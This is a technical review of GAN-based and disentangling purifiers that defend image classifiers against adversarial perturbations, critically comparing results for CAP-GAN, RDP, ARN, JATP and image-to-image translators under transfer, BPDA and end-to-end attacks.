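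The analogy with selfies is imperfect because FGSM changes almost every pixel by the same amount. The auxiliary classifier is also a detector trained on one attack at one perturbation budget, and Gong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector missed nearly all FGSM images when the budget was smaller than in training.

The other feature loss, called the semantic loss, compares the classifier's outputs on generated and real images, much as HGD does. It first softens them by dividing the logits z by a temperature τ:

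pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 10, 5 and 0. At temperature τ = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero, so the output carries little information beyond the top class. At τ = 10, the value used in CAP-GAN, they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The purifier then has to reproduce the classifier's ranking of the wrong classes as well as its top class. The loss is the KL divergence between the two softened outputs, multiplied by τ² to offset the smaller gradients at high temperature.

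This loss appears to need matched pairs, so CAP-GAN probably isn't an unpaired method, although CycleGAN was designed for unpaired data. The loss compares f(T(x + δ)) with f(x), which makes sense only if x is the clean original of the same image. With an unrelated x, it could train the purifier to make the classifier score an attacked truck as a cat. Kang and colleagues had the pairs because they made the adversarial images themselves. Unlike CycleAdvGAN, CAP-GAN doesn't need true labels, because it uses the classifier's output on the clean image instead.

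Kang and colleagues also apply the semantic loss to clean images passed through T, and to clean images passed through R and then T. For images that R has perturbed, they describe the target in the text as the classifier's output on real adversarial images, but their formula uses its output on clean images, apparently by mistake.

The total loss gives the pixel terms a weight of α = 0.7 and the feature terms a weight of 0.3.

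### Accuracy from weak attackers to strong ones

Without a purifier, the ResNet classifier labelled 92.8% of clean images correctly and 0.01% after 40 steps of PGD. Kang and colleagues then put CAP-GAN, APE-GAN and HGD in front of it, and also trained a classifier of the kind that Mądry and colleagues had used for adversarial training. All attacks below have ε = 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

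| Test | APE-GAN | HGD | CAP-GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.15 | 87.68 | 85.62 | 78.1 |
| Transfer, PGD, 40 steps | 72.32 | 84.39 | 84.43 | 77.46 |
| Classifier-only, PGD, 40 steps | 55.32 | 84.77 | 83.93 | – |
| BPDA with identity, 40 steps | 0.09 | 71.78 | 78.27 | – |
| Query, SPSA | 51.33 | 31.26 | 79.28 | – |
| Query, Square, five restarts | 24.03 | 14.26 | 43.6 | – |
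| End-to-end, FGSM | 18.96 | 26.6 | 53.11 | 58.46 |
| End-to-end, PGD, 7 steps | 0.58 | 0.67 | 25.17 | 48.09 |
| End-to-end, PGD, 40 steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 6.58 | 45.22 |

In the transfer and classifier-only tests, CAP-GAN loses less than two points from its clean accuracy. HGD does about as well, while APE-GAN, which trains with only a pixel loss and a discriminator, does clearly worse. For the transfer test, Kang and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute model with the same architecture and training data as the target. They found that the adversarial images made with it at this budget were too weak to represent a serious attacker, so they also tried budgets of up to 32/255.

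Square Attack cut CAP-GAN's accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 78.27% under BPDA. A query attack shouldn't beat a working gradient attack, so this gap should cast doubt on the BPDA result. The other query attack, SPSA, estimates gradients from the system's responses to random input changes. It missed the weakness almost completely, so one failed query attack is weak evidence of robustness.

CAP-GAN's accuracy under the end-to-end attack fell from 25.17% after 7 steps to 6.58% after 40, and was still falling when the test ended. Kang and colleagues don't report runs of more than 40 steps, so the true robust accuracy may well be close to zero. Adversarial training lost only three points between 7 and 40 steps.

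The CAP-GAN paper's abstract says that the method outperforms other pre-processing defences, and under end-to-end attack it does, with 6.58% accuracy against 0.02% for APE-GAN and 0.01% for HGD. The paper calls CAP-GAN "relatively less robust" than adversarial training, which understates a gap of almost 39 points. CAP-GAN is 7.5 points more accurate on clean images, but with these figures, adversarial training has the higher overall accuracy once about one image in six comes from the end-to-end attacker.

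### Why BPDA misses the weakness

For a purifier T and a loss L computed from the classifier's output, the exact gradient is

∇ₓL(f(T(x))) = J(x)ᵀ g,

where g is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image. J is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. BPDA replaces J with the identity and follows g alone.

Kang and colleagues chose BPDA because they expected it to exploit the fact that T barely changes clean images. But T(x) ≈ x on those images doesn't determine how T's output changes when a small perturbation is added. If T removes the perturbation completely, its output doesn't change, whereas the identity would pass the perturbation on in full.

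A purifier in the two-pixel example can leave both clean images unchanged and still mislead BPDA. Let it overcorrect by replacing x2 with −0.5·x2:

| Attack on (1, 0), ε = 0.3 | Attacked image | After purification | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | (0.7, −0.3) | (0.7, 0.15) | 1.45 |
| End-to-end | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.15) | −0.05 |

BPDA uses the classifier's gradient, so it lowers both pixels. The purifier reverses the change in the second pixel, which raises the score above that of the clean image. The end-to-end attacker accounts for this reversal, raises the second pixel instead, and flips the label. The same happens for (−1, 0) with the signs reversed, so this purifier has 100% accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an end-to-end attack.

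HGD tends to overcorrect by subtracting more than the whole perturbation, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap in its results this explains. CAP-GAN may have a similar tendency, because its semantic loss also rewards changes that restore the classifier's scores without restoring the pixels.

The weighting of CAP-GAN's losses gives more direct evidence. A higher α puts more weight on the pixel losses:

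| α | Transfer, PGD, 40 steps | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.67% | 82.71% |
| 0.7 | 84.43% | 78.27% |
| 0.9 | 83.76% | 63.19% |

Kang and colleagues suggest that the pixel losses bring the purifier's derivative closer to the identity, which makes BPDA's approximation more accurate. If so, some of the gain at low α comes from making BPDA less accurate. At α = 0.5, BPDA did no more damage than adversarial images transferred from another classifier. End-to-end attacks on the three versions would show whether robustness also changed, but they report one only for the final model.

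The approximation was not technically necessary, because CAP-GAN is an ordinary differentiable network. Athalye and colleagues note that ordinary gradients through the combined network are often enough for a smooth purifier.

Attacks rank in the same order against much newer defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models, against attacks with ε = 4/255. On average, classifier-only PGD fooled the defended system on 16% of images, and BPDA did so on 48%. An attack that followed gradients through a simplified diffusion purifier succeeded on 79%, even though it had no access to the eight purifiers.

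### What the added losses contribute

Kang and colleagues also trained versions of CAP-GAN with parts removed:

| Version | Clean | Transfer, PGD, 40 steps | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel losses only | 90.5% | 77.67% | 0.34% |
| Pixel losses and attention | 88.0% | 75.05% | 0.2% |
| Pixel losses and semantic loss | 83.53% | 81.75% | 38.71% |
| All losses, no cycle training | 82.39% | 80.67% | 58.18% |
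| Complete CAP-GAN | 85.62% | 84.43% | 78.27% |

The version with only pixel losses is essentially a CycleGAN between clean and adversarial images. It has the best clean accuracy in the table and 77.67% accuracy on transferred PGD images, but it loses almost all its accuracy under BPDA. A paper that left out the BPDA test could have presented it as a good defence.

The CIFAR-10 results on CycleAdvGAN and the UNICAD denoiser come from classifier-only tests, so they could reflect real robustness or none at all. CAP-GAN scored near 84% in such tests but only 6.58% end to end. HGD scored slightly higher than CAP-GAN in the classifier-only setting and 0.01% end to end.

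Attention alone made the purifier slightly worse on every measure. But with cycle training, adding attention to the pixel and semantic losses raised accuracy under BPDA from 38.71% to 78.27%. Kang and colleagues credit the cycle for making the combination work, and the 20-point drop without it fits that explanation. But they give only one figure for each version, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

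These gains are also hard to interpret because they come from transfer attacks and BPDA. Under end-to-end PGD, HGD and APE-GAN both score practically zero, so HGD's lead under BPDA (71.78% against 0.09%) is weak evidence that a loss on the classifier's outputs makes a purifier far more robust. CAP-GAN scores 6.58% under end-to-end PGD, and its lead over both rivals under Square Attack suggests a real difference, but it is unclear which part of its design is responsible.

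### Purifiers in front of a robust classifier

A natural idea is to combine the two approaches and put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, tried this with APE-GAN and HGD. Their attacks had full access to both networks and a budget of 8/255. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues:

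| Purifier | Clean | End-to-end PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-GAN | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but both purifiers made the system easier to attack. HGD did far more harm than APE-GAN, although it had done much better in the classifier-only and BPDA tests at KAIST. Lee and Kim found that SODEF, another test-time defence, did similar damage. Under AutoAttack with direct gradients, SODEF lowered accuracy from 53.69% for the classifier alone to 49.28%.

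A purifier can do this by enlarging the perturbation. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for changes of up to eight brightness steps, but an attacker can choose a change of that size that the purifier then enlarges. Zhou and colleagues found that the attacked images were an average distance of 7.51 from the clean images before purification and 18.68 after it. The attack on APE-GAN in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* had the same effect.

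Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training the purifier on a fixed set of attacks against the classifier alone, which include no perturbations aimed at the purifier's own weaknesses. When they retrained APE-GAN and HGD on end-to-end attacks, both became more robust, but the combined systems were still less robust than the classifier without a purifier.

Their own purifier, JATP, also trains on attacks against both networks. These attacks are designed to disrupt the features in an internal layer as much as possible rather than to cause a wrong label. Training on them should make the purifier less specific to one attack. The loss combines the pixel difference between the purified and clean images with terms for the classifier's label and features. In the test above, JATP reached 41.65% accuracy under end-to-end PGD, and clean accuracy rose to 83.65%.

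JATP removed most of the damage, but it didn't make the classifier more robust. A variant whose purifier was trained together with a classifier reached 43.89%, 0.6 points higher than with no purifier. This was the largest gain under PGD for any purifier on the three robust classifiers in this comparison.

These tests didn't include CAP-GAN, which Kang and colleagues paired only with an ordinary classifier. However, they trained it on images made by attacking the classifier alone, which is the practice Zhou and colleagues criticise. R adds variety to those images, but its losses train it to imitate them rather than to find perturbations that T fails to remove.

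## RDP: separating the perturbation from the picture

CAP-GAN and most of the other purifiers encode an attacked image once and rely on training to keep the perturbation out of the result. Another approach uses one encoder for the image's content and a second for the perturbation, then decodes from the content code alone. Researchers call this separation disentangling. Bai, Zhao and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used it to build Representation Disentangled Purification (RDP), introduced in *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (2022).

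### Two codes instead of one

Let x′ be an attacked image and x its clean original. A disentangling purifier computes a content code c and a perturbation code p from x′, and aims for

G(c) = x and R(c, p) = x′,

where the decoder G uses only the content and the decoder R uses both codes. After training, the defender needs only the content encoder and G.

UNIT's single shared code creates a conflict because its losses require the same code to produce both the clean image and the attacked one. With a separate code for the perturbation, training can require exact reconstruction of x′ without forcing any trace of the attack into c.

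Even with two codes, some of the perturbation may end up in c, or the whole picture in p. *Unsupervised Domain-Specific Deblurring via Disentangled Representations* (2019) addresses this problem for blurred photographs, without matched pairs of sharp and blurred images. A sharp photograph contains no blur, so the encoder for sharp photographs can only learn content. The content encoder for blurred photographs shares its last layer. To keep content out of the blur code, the system combines the blur code of one photograph with the content code of another and must produce a blurred version of the second. A KL loss also limits how much the blur code can hold.

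The swap works for blur because blur taken from one picture is still blur on another. An adversarial perturbation may not fool the classifier when it is moved to a different image. In the two-pixel example, the classifier's score is x1 + 5·x2, and FGSM flips the label of (1, 0) by subtracting 0.3 from both pixels. The same change turns the other clean image, (−1, 0), into (−1.3, −0.3). This lowers its score from −1 to −2.8, so the classifier still labels it minus, by a wider margin.

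Bai and colleagues write that they know of no earlier purifier based on disentangling. But Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, the CycleAdvGAN group, had already presented a paper on the idea, *Unsupervised Adversarial Perturbation Eliminating via Disentangled Representations*, at the CACRE conference in July 2019.

### How RDP trains

RDP has a purifier P and a reconstructor R, each with its own encoder and decoder, and a discriminator. It also uses a feature extractor F, a frozen network that has already learned from ImageNet. The training set is 25,000 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each class. One training step works as follows:

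1. PGD changes each clean image x by up to 16/255 per pixel, so as to move its features in F as far as possible from their original values. The result is x′.
2. The purifier encodes x′ into a content code and decodes this into a clean picture, P(x′).
3. The reconstructor encodes x′ into a second code, joins it to the content code, and decodes the two together into a copy of x′.
4. The losses update the purifier and the reconstructor, and the discriminator learns to tell P(x′) from x.

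The attack in step 1 comes from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which used it to train a purifier called NRP. The attack needs no labels and doesn't involve the classifier that the purifier will protect. Bai and colleagues therefore say that RDP assumes nothing about the attacks it will face. This is true in that RDP doesn't train on its test attacks, but all its training perturbations come from PGD against one network with one perturbation budget.

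The purifier minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | F's features for P(x′) and for x | 1 |
| Latent | The content codes of x′ and x | 0.1 |
| Pixel | P(x′) and x | 0.01 |
| GAN | The discriminator's scores for P(x′) and x | 0.0001 |

The first three losses compare an attacked image with its own original, so RDP needs matched pairs, although Bai and colleagues describe the training as self-supervised. The reconstructor has its own feature loss and pixel loss, which compare its output with x′.

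Bai and colleagues also removed the connections that let fine detail bypass the code, because these could pass adversarial patterns straight to the output. HGD's U-Net has such connections.

### What the reconstructor contributes

Bai and colleagues argue that a purifier with a single branch will overfit to the perturbations it trains on because perturbations, unlike random noise, depend on the picture. They added the reconstructor so that RDP would also model the perturbations.

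Their published algorithm doesn't make clear how this helps. It updates the purifier and the reconstructor each to minimise its own loss, and the purifier's loss doesn't depend on the reconstructor. Taken literally, this means the reconstructor branch couldn't affect the purifier. But accuracy on attacked images fell when Bai and colleagues removed that branch, so presumably the reconstructor's loss also trains the purifier's encoder.

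If so, it may push that encoder in the wrong direction, because the reconstructor has to copy the attacked image and a trace of the perturbation in the content code can only make this easier. The latent loss pushes the other way, since it penalises any difference between the codes of x′ and x. No loss limits what the second code can hold, so it could in principle contain the entire attacked image.

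Bai and colleagues replaced the content code of one attacked image with random noise and ran the reconstructor again. They conclude from the output that RDP separates content from perturbation. The test can show whether the reconstructor relies on the content code, but not whether that code is free of the perturbation, as a defender needs it to be.

Removing the feature loss lowered accuracy a good deal, while removing the latent, pixel or GAN loss lowered it only slightly. This suggests that much of RDP's strength comes from an idea HGD had already used, which is to train a denoiser to match a network's internal responses to an image instead of the image's pixels.

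### Accuracy on transferred images

Bai and colleagues tested RDP on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the NIPS 2017 competition, with ε = 16/255. The protected classifier had gone through a form of adversarial training. In the main experiment, the attacker had access to neither this classifier nor the purifier and computed the perturbations on other networks.

All five attacks are versions of FGSM. The last four repeat its step and add devices that help the images transfer to other networks. MI-FGSM adds momentum, DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture, and the other two also exploit the way networks respond to shifted or rescaled copies. These are the accuracies, converted from the published error rates, for attacks computed on a network called Inception v4:

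| Purifier | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM | SINI-TIDIM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 76.3% | 72.1% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 47.8% | 62.8% |
| HGD | 96.5% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 61.3% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| NRP | 93.1% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| RDP | 95.7% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 86.8% | 92.0% |

HGD performs best only against FGSM, which generated much of its training data. RDP also left accuracy on clean images at the classifier's original 97.6%, whereas other defences lowered it by up to 7.1 points.

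The comparison omits the classifier without a purifier, so it is unclear how much of the 92% accuracy is due to RDP. Just rounding the pixels to fewer brightness levels gave 89.9% accuracy on the FGSM images, which suggests that some of these attacks were weak. According to the abstract, RDP reduces the success rate of attacks computed on several networks at once from 61.7% to 14.9%. But 61.7% matches the average error rate of a rival defence based on super-resolution, not that of an undefended classifier.

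A more informative experiment varied the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Unlike Gong and colleagues' detector, RDP still worked at budgets smaller than the one used in training. Across the six budgets, its average accuracy was higher than HGD's or NRP's and varied less.

### Attackers who know about RDP

In two further tests, the attacker had some knowledge of the defence. In the first, the attacker knew that a purifier was in use, trained a similar one, and attacked it with BPDA combined with TI-DIM. Bai and colleagues used NRP as the attacker's purifier and ResNet-152 as the classifier. They report that RDP's accuracy fell only slightly and conclude that RDP resists BPDA. But this is still a transfer attack, because the attacker never computed a gradient on RDP or at an image that RDP had purified.

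In the second test, the attacker had access to both RDP and the classifier. Bai and colleagues first added a layer of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, to RDP. They found that this version was clearly more robust than an adversarially trained classifier.

This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The attack was PGD with only ten steps, and CAP-GAN's results show how much further accuracy can fall in a longer run. It was also targeted, so it had to produce one chosen label out of a thousand, which is harder than causing just any error. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the noise or give RDP's accuracy without the noise, so the result doesn't show whether the purifier or the noise stopped the attack.

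Results for NRP give reason for doubt, because RDP trains with the same attack. In the JATP experiments by Zhou and colleagues, putting NRP in front of the adversarially trained classifier lowered accuracy under end-to-end PGD from 43.29% to 13.71%, so training on disrupted features didn't protect NRP. RDP wasn't tested in those experiments, and its second branch may make some difference.

### Keeping what different attacks share

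ARN, a related method from *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), starts from the observation that different attacks on one photograph all leave its main content intact. It tries to encode only what stays the same across attacks. Zhou is also the first author of JATP.

ARN attacks each training image in K ways, and an encoder turns each attacked image into a code. A discriminator predicts from the code which attack was used, while the encoder learns to produce codes for which the discriminator assigns every attack the same probability, 1/K. A second loss pulls the codes from each attack towards a standard normal distribution, so that codes from an unfamiliar attack are more likely to fall in the same region. The decoder rebuilds the clean image from the code, and training compares its output with the original.

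The discriminator removes only the traces that distinguish one training attack from another. If all the training attacks leave the same trace, that trace counts as invariant too, and only the comparison with the clean original discourages the encoder from keeping it. The main version of ARN was trained on targeted and untargeted PGD, which have a lot in common.

On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues protected a ResNet with 92.33% clean accuracy. Apart from the attack with a larger budget, PGD and AutoAttack had ε = 8/255. STA bends the picture slightly instead of changing its brightness. These accuracies are also converted from error rates:

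| Attack | Used in training | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.59% | 91.79% |
| PGD | Yes | 60.56% | 61.34% |
| AutoAttack | No | 57.66% | 61.06% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | No | 42.03% | 50.55% |
| JSMA | No | 61.35% | 64.51% |
| STA | No | 57.11% | 63.19% |

ARN beats HGD by less than a point on the attack both had trained on and by three to nine points on the others, so it seems to generalise better. ARN also worked about as well with two other classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues removed the attack-type discriminator, ARN's advantage on unseen attacks disappeared.

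All these attacks ignored the purifier. BPDA with 40 steps of PGD cut ARN's accuracy from 61.34% to 39.53%, though APE-GAN did far worse, at 10.94%. For end-to-end attacks, Zhou and colleagues give results only on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, targeted PGD left ARN with 98.71% accuracy when it ignored the purifier and 41.48% when it went through it. HGD kept 37.5% in the end-to-end test. (At ε = 0.5, ARN's accuracy was 0.05%, but that budget lets an attacker turn every digit into plain grey.)

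So learning what attacks have in common helped against unfamiliar attacks on the classifier, but much less against an attack on the purifier. As a next step, Zhou and colleagues suggested exposing the purifier to attackers during training, which JATP does.

### When the perturbation is part of the content

Disentangling suits properties that vary independently, such as the shape of an object and the colour of the light. A perturbation, however, depends on both the image and the classifier. In the two-pixel example, FGSM subtracts 0.3 from each pixel of the plus image and adds 0.3 to each pixel of the minus image, so anyone could tell an image's class from its perturbation alone.

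A purifier can separate the two perfectly on its training data and still be open to attack. Let the content code be x1 − x2 and the perturbation code be x2, and let the purifier decode the content code c into (c, 0):

| Image | Content code | Perturbation code | Purified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| FGSM, (0.7, −0.3) | 1 | −0.3 | (1, 0) |
| End-to-end, (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | (0.4, 0) |

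On clean and FGSM images, RDP's feature, latent and pixel losses would all be zero, and the two codes together rebuild the attacked image exactly. BPDA does no damage either, because it produces the same image as FGSM. The end-to-end attacker raises the second pixel instead, which changes the content code by 0.6, twice the budget. The label doesn't change at this budget, but it flips once the budget exceeds 0.5. A purifier that set x2 to zero would preserve the label up to a budget of 1.

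Real images pose a further problem, because a perturbation may consist of the same patterns that a classifier uses to recognise ordinary objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial images to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy or create. In one experiment, they perturbed images so that a classifier would assign each one a chosen label, relabelled the images to match, and trained a new classifier on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier still learned to recognise ordinary images.

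If an attacker makes a cat look like a dog by adding faint but real dog features, those features belong in the content code as much as the cat's whiskers do. A purifier could discard all such features, but an ordinary classifier relies on them, so accuracy on clean images would probably fall. A purifier that keeps them has to work out which were in the original photograph and which the attacker added.

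A later paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the two even harder to separate. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), however, distinguishes attacks that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of network weights. A content code might have a better chance of leaving out these bugs.

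*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later defence, separates the codes more directly than RDP does. It uses a diffusion model with one code for whatever determines the label and another for everything else, such as background and fur colour. An extra loss penalises any information the two codes share. The system purifies the image, searches for the codes that best explain it, and then classifies from the label code without decoding a new picture.

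They first tried the idea on artificial data. Under a strong PGD attack, a model with separated codes kept 71.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for a similar model with a single code. But they had generated the data from two independent sources, so the assumption behind disentangling was true by construction.

On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff reached 83.01% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Without the purification step, its accuracy was 69.14%, slightly below the 70.90% of the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. CausalDiff reached 88.48% under BPDA with averaged gradients, the weaker attack. Attacks that use exact gradients might lower these figures considerably, as they have for other diffusion purifiers.

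## The Kyushu translators: what matched training pairs add

RDP and ARN both compare a purified image with its clean original, so they need matched pairs. A group at Kyushu University in Japan uses pairs more directly. In *Versatile Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Image Recognition*, Zhang, Yao and Sakurai (2024) trained a network to turn each attacked image back into its original, and they report that accuracy rose from nearly zero to an average of 86%. The group's 2025 follow-up, *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, reports an average of 72% for a modified network.

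### One right answer for each image

The 2024 translator builds on pix2pix, which Isola, Zhu and colleagues, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, designed for tasks such as turning aerial photographs into maps. Pix2pix is a conditional GAN, which means that the discriminator sees the input as well as the output. In the Kyushu system it receives an attacked image together with either the true original or the translator's version, and has to tell which it was given. The translator minimises

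L = L_GAN + λ₁ · ‖x − T(x + δ)‖₁ + λ₂ · L_perceptual.

The middle term is the pixel loss, and it can only be computed if the original x is known. In the two-pixel example, the attacked image (0.7, −0.3) came from (1, 0), and four possible outputs have these losses:

| Output of the translator | Pixel loss |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), the original | 0 |
| (0.85, −0.15), half repaired | 0.3 |
| (0.7, −0.3), unchanged | 0.6 |
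| (−1, 0), the wrong class | 2 |

UNIT's losses don't distinguish the first row from the last, so detecting a faint leftover perturbation depends on a discriminator. With matched pairs, the defender doesn't need to assume shared codes. Training also involves no round trip, so it doesn't reward the translator for hiding a trace of what it removed. Two attacked versions of the same photograph have the same training target.

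A discriminator that judges only realism is a poor substitute. When Isola and colleagues trained with one, the generator largely ignored its input.

The Kyushu translator is a U-Net, like the denoiser that did so poorly with only a pixel loss in the experiments by Liao and colleagues. Its success therefore probably depends a good deal on the third term in its loss, the perceptual loss. This term compares the features that VGG19, a separate pre-trained network, extracts from the output and from the original.

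Zhang and colleagues kept λ₁ at 100 and lowered λ₂ in stages, from 100 for the first 40 passes over the data to 50 for the next 30 and 1 for the last 30. They wanted to get the content right first and then the details. They say this gave better reconstructions than fixed weights of 100 and 1, but they don't report accuracy for the fixed weights or for a translator without the perceptual loss.

### One translator for six attacks

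The translator is meant to handle many kinds of attack without a separate model for each. For training, Zhang and colleagues took 18 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 classes and attacked three per class with each of six methods, which gave 18,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. All the attacks targeted Inception v3, the classifier the researchers wanted to protect. All except Carlini–Wagner had a perturbation budget of 16/255, because stronger training attacks produced a better translator.

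They also trained six specialist translators, each on a single attack. The test used 5,000 other photographs and a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. DeepFool was the only attack that no translator had trained on. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | No purifier | Specialist | Combined translator | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.75 | 92.1 | 97.3 |
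| FGSM | 25.8 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 51.3 |
| BIM | 1.8 | 90.42 | 87.3 | 19.72 |
| PGD | 2.4 | 88.4 | 86.76 | 21.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 86.34 | 89.3 | 14.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| AutoAttack | 0.5 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 20.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 76.34 | 80.3 | 88.9 |

(For clean images and DeepFool, the specialist column gives the mean of all six specialists.)

The combined translator comes close to the specialists on their own attacks. It is 1.6 points worse on PGD, although the paper's abstract says that it beats the specialists on both PGD and MI-FGSM.

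On average, the specialists scored 87.6% on the attack they trained on and 75.7% on the other five. Similarity between attacks did not reliably predict how well a specialist would generalise. The PGD specialist scored 78.5% on Carlini–Wagner images but only 65.3% on MI-FGSM, which, like PGD, takes repeated gradient steps. The average drop of 12 points on other attacks gives some support to the Lancaster group's argument that training on pairs ties a purifier to its training attack. But any purifier might lose as much on unfamiliar attacks. Testing whether the pairs caused the drop would require training an unpaired translator on the same images, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

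The claim that the combined translator resists unknown attacks rests on DeepFool, which is an easy test. DeepFool moves an image only just past the point where the label changes, so almost any disturbance may push it back. Randomly resizing the image, which requires no training, scored 88.9% on DeepFool and 90.1% on Carlini–Wagner, better than the translator on both, but only 21.3% on PGD. Leaving PGD or AutoAttack out of the combined training set would have been a harder test.

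Zhang and colleagues also noticed that saving and reloading the attacked images, even in a lossless format, made the undefended classifier much more accurate against some of the attacks. They therefore tested on the raw, unsaved pixel values, and they suggest that this may be why the rival defences did worse than in their own papers.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Liao and colleagues found that Inception v3 labels 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, not 100%. The 2024 test must therefore have counted only photographs the classifier got right before the attack, or done something equivalent. An accuracy of 85% on this scale corresponds to roughly 65% of all photographs.

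HGD, a 2017 method, kept 75.2% accuracy in a classifier-only test at ε = 4/255, which is 98% of the same classifier's accuracy on clean images. The Kyushu translator kept about 85% at a smaller budget. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the attacks on HGD took at most four steps and partly targeted a group of networks, but the older method looks at least as good. Zhang and colleagues didn't include HGD in their comparison.

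After translation, the classifier also mislabels about 8% of the clean images it had labelled correctly. Like UNIT and CycleAdvGAN, the translator was never trained to leave clean images unchanged. Based on the table's averages, a service would label more images correctly with the translator only if at least one image in eleven was attacked.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a running time. A U-Net processes an image in a single pass, so it should be fast, and they ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

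### Why 86% and 72% can't be compared

The 2025 translator adds residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose output is added to their input. A residual block only has to learn what to change, which suits a task where the correct output is almost the same as the input. The group also tested whether a translator works with a classifier other than the one it was trained with.

The averages of 72% and 86.03% measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that the new blocks made things worse. The 86.03% includes the 92.1% on clean images, and without them it falls to 85.2%. It also covers only Inception v3, the classifier that all the training attacks had targeted. The 2025 experiments include other classifiers, where a translator may well do worse. The attacks on Inception v3 seem to be the same in both papers, since the undefended accuracies match. Measuring what the residual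 blocks contribute would require running both translators on the same images with the same classifier.

Transfer between classifiers is plausible, since HGD transferred between them. HGD also worked on new kinds of object. Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where it raised accuracy from 15.4% to 73.9% at ε = 4/255. What it learned about perturbations evidently depended little on the content of the images. All these results come from attacks designed without accounting for the denoiser.

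### What pairs cost

A defender who makes the attacks already has the clean original of each attacked image, so matched pairs take no extra work to collect. One original can also be attacked many times, and Liao and colleagues turned 30,000 clean images into 210,000 attacked ones. The Lancaster and CycleAdvGAN teams made their own attacks too, so ignoring the matches lost them the most direct training signal available without making their data any easier to collect.

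Making attacks worth training on takes the most compute. Attacks on a fixed classifier need computing only once, but an end-to-end attack also depends on the purifier's weights. These change with every training step, so the defender has to keep computing new attacks. Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-GAN and HGD in this way. Each new attacked image is still paired with its original, but the purifier loses much of its computational advantage over adversarial training.

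Training on matched pairs can also lead a translator to rely on clues that only some attacks leave. FGSM usually computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation may reveal that label, a problem known as label leaking. The translator can lower its pixel loss by using any clue that helps it predict the original image, including one that another attack won't provide. The attacks that Zhou and colleagues used to train JATP avoid this problem because they don't use labels. Zhang and colleagues don't say which label their attacks used.

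Unpaired training is useful when the originals are missing. Suppose a photo-sharing service finds thousands of uploads that fool its classifier, and nobody knows how the attacker made them. The service can't get the originals or reproduce the attack on its own photographs. Zhu and colleagues developed CycleGAN for cases like this, where there are no matched pairs. The attacked uploads would be one domain and clean photographs the other.

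Even then, the service first has to identify which uploads were attacked, and it needs many of them. If attackers favour certain subjects, the discriminator may learn to recognise those subjects instead of the perturbation. One compromise would be to train a reverse translator to imitate the unknown attack, then apply it to clean photographs to create matched pairs. The usefulness of these pairs would depend on how closely the translator imitated the attack.

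Printed images are an intermediate case. Zhang and colleagues plan to test their translator in an app that photographs printed adversarial pictures. The originals exist, but a photograph of a print has a different angle, lighting and scale, so its pixels don't line up with the original's. A pixel loss would penalise the translator for these differences unless someone aligned the images first.

### Attacks on the classifier alone

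Both Kyushu papers tested only attacks run on the classifier without the translator, including AutoAttack. The 83.7% in the 2024 table is therefore the share of images the translator could repair after AutoAttack had fooled Inception v3. It is unknown how well the translator and classifier together would withstand AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for BPDA, query attacks on the complete system, or attacks using gradients computed through the translator.

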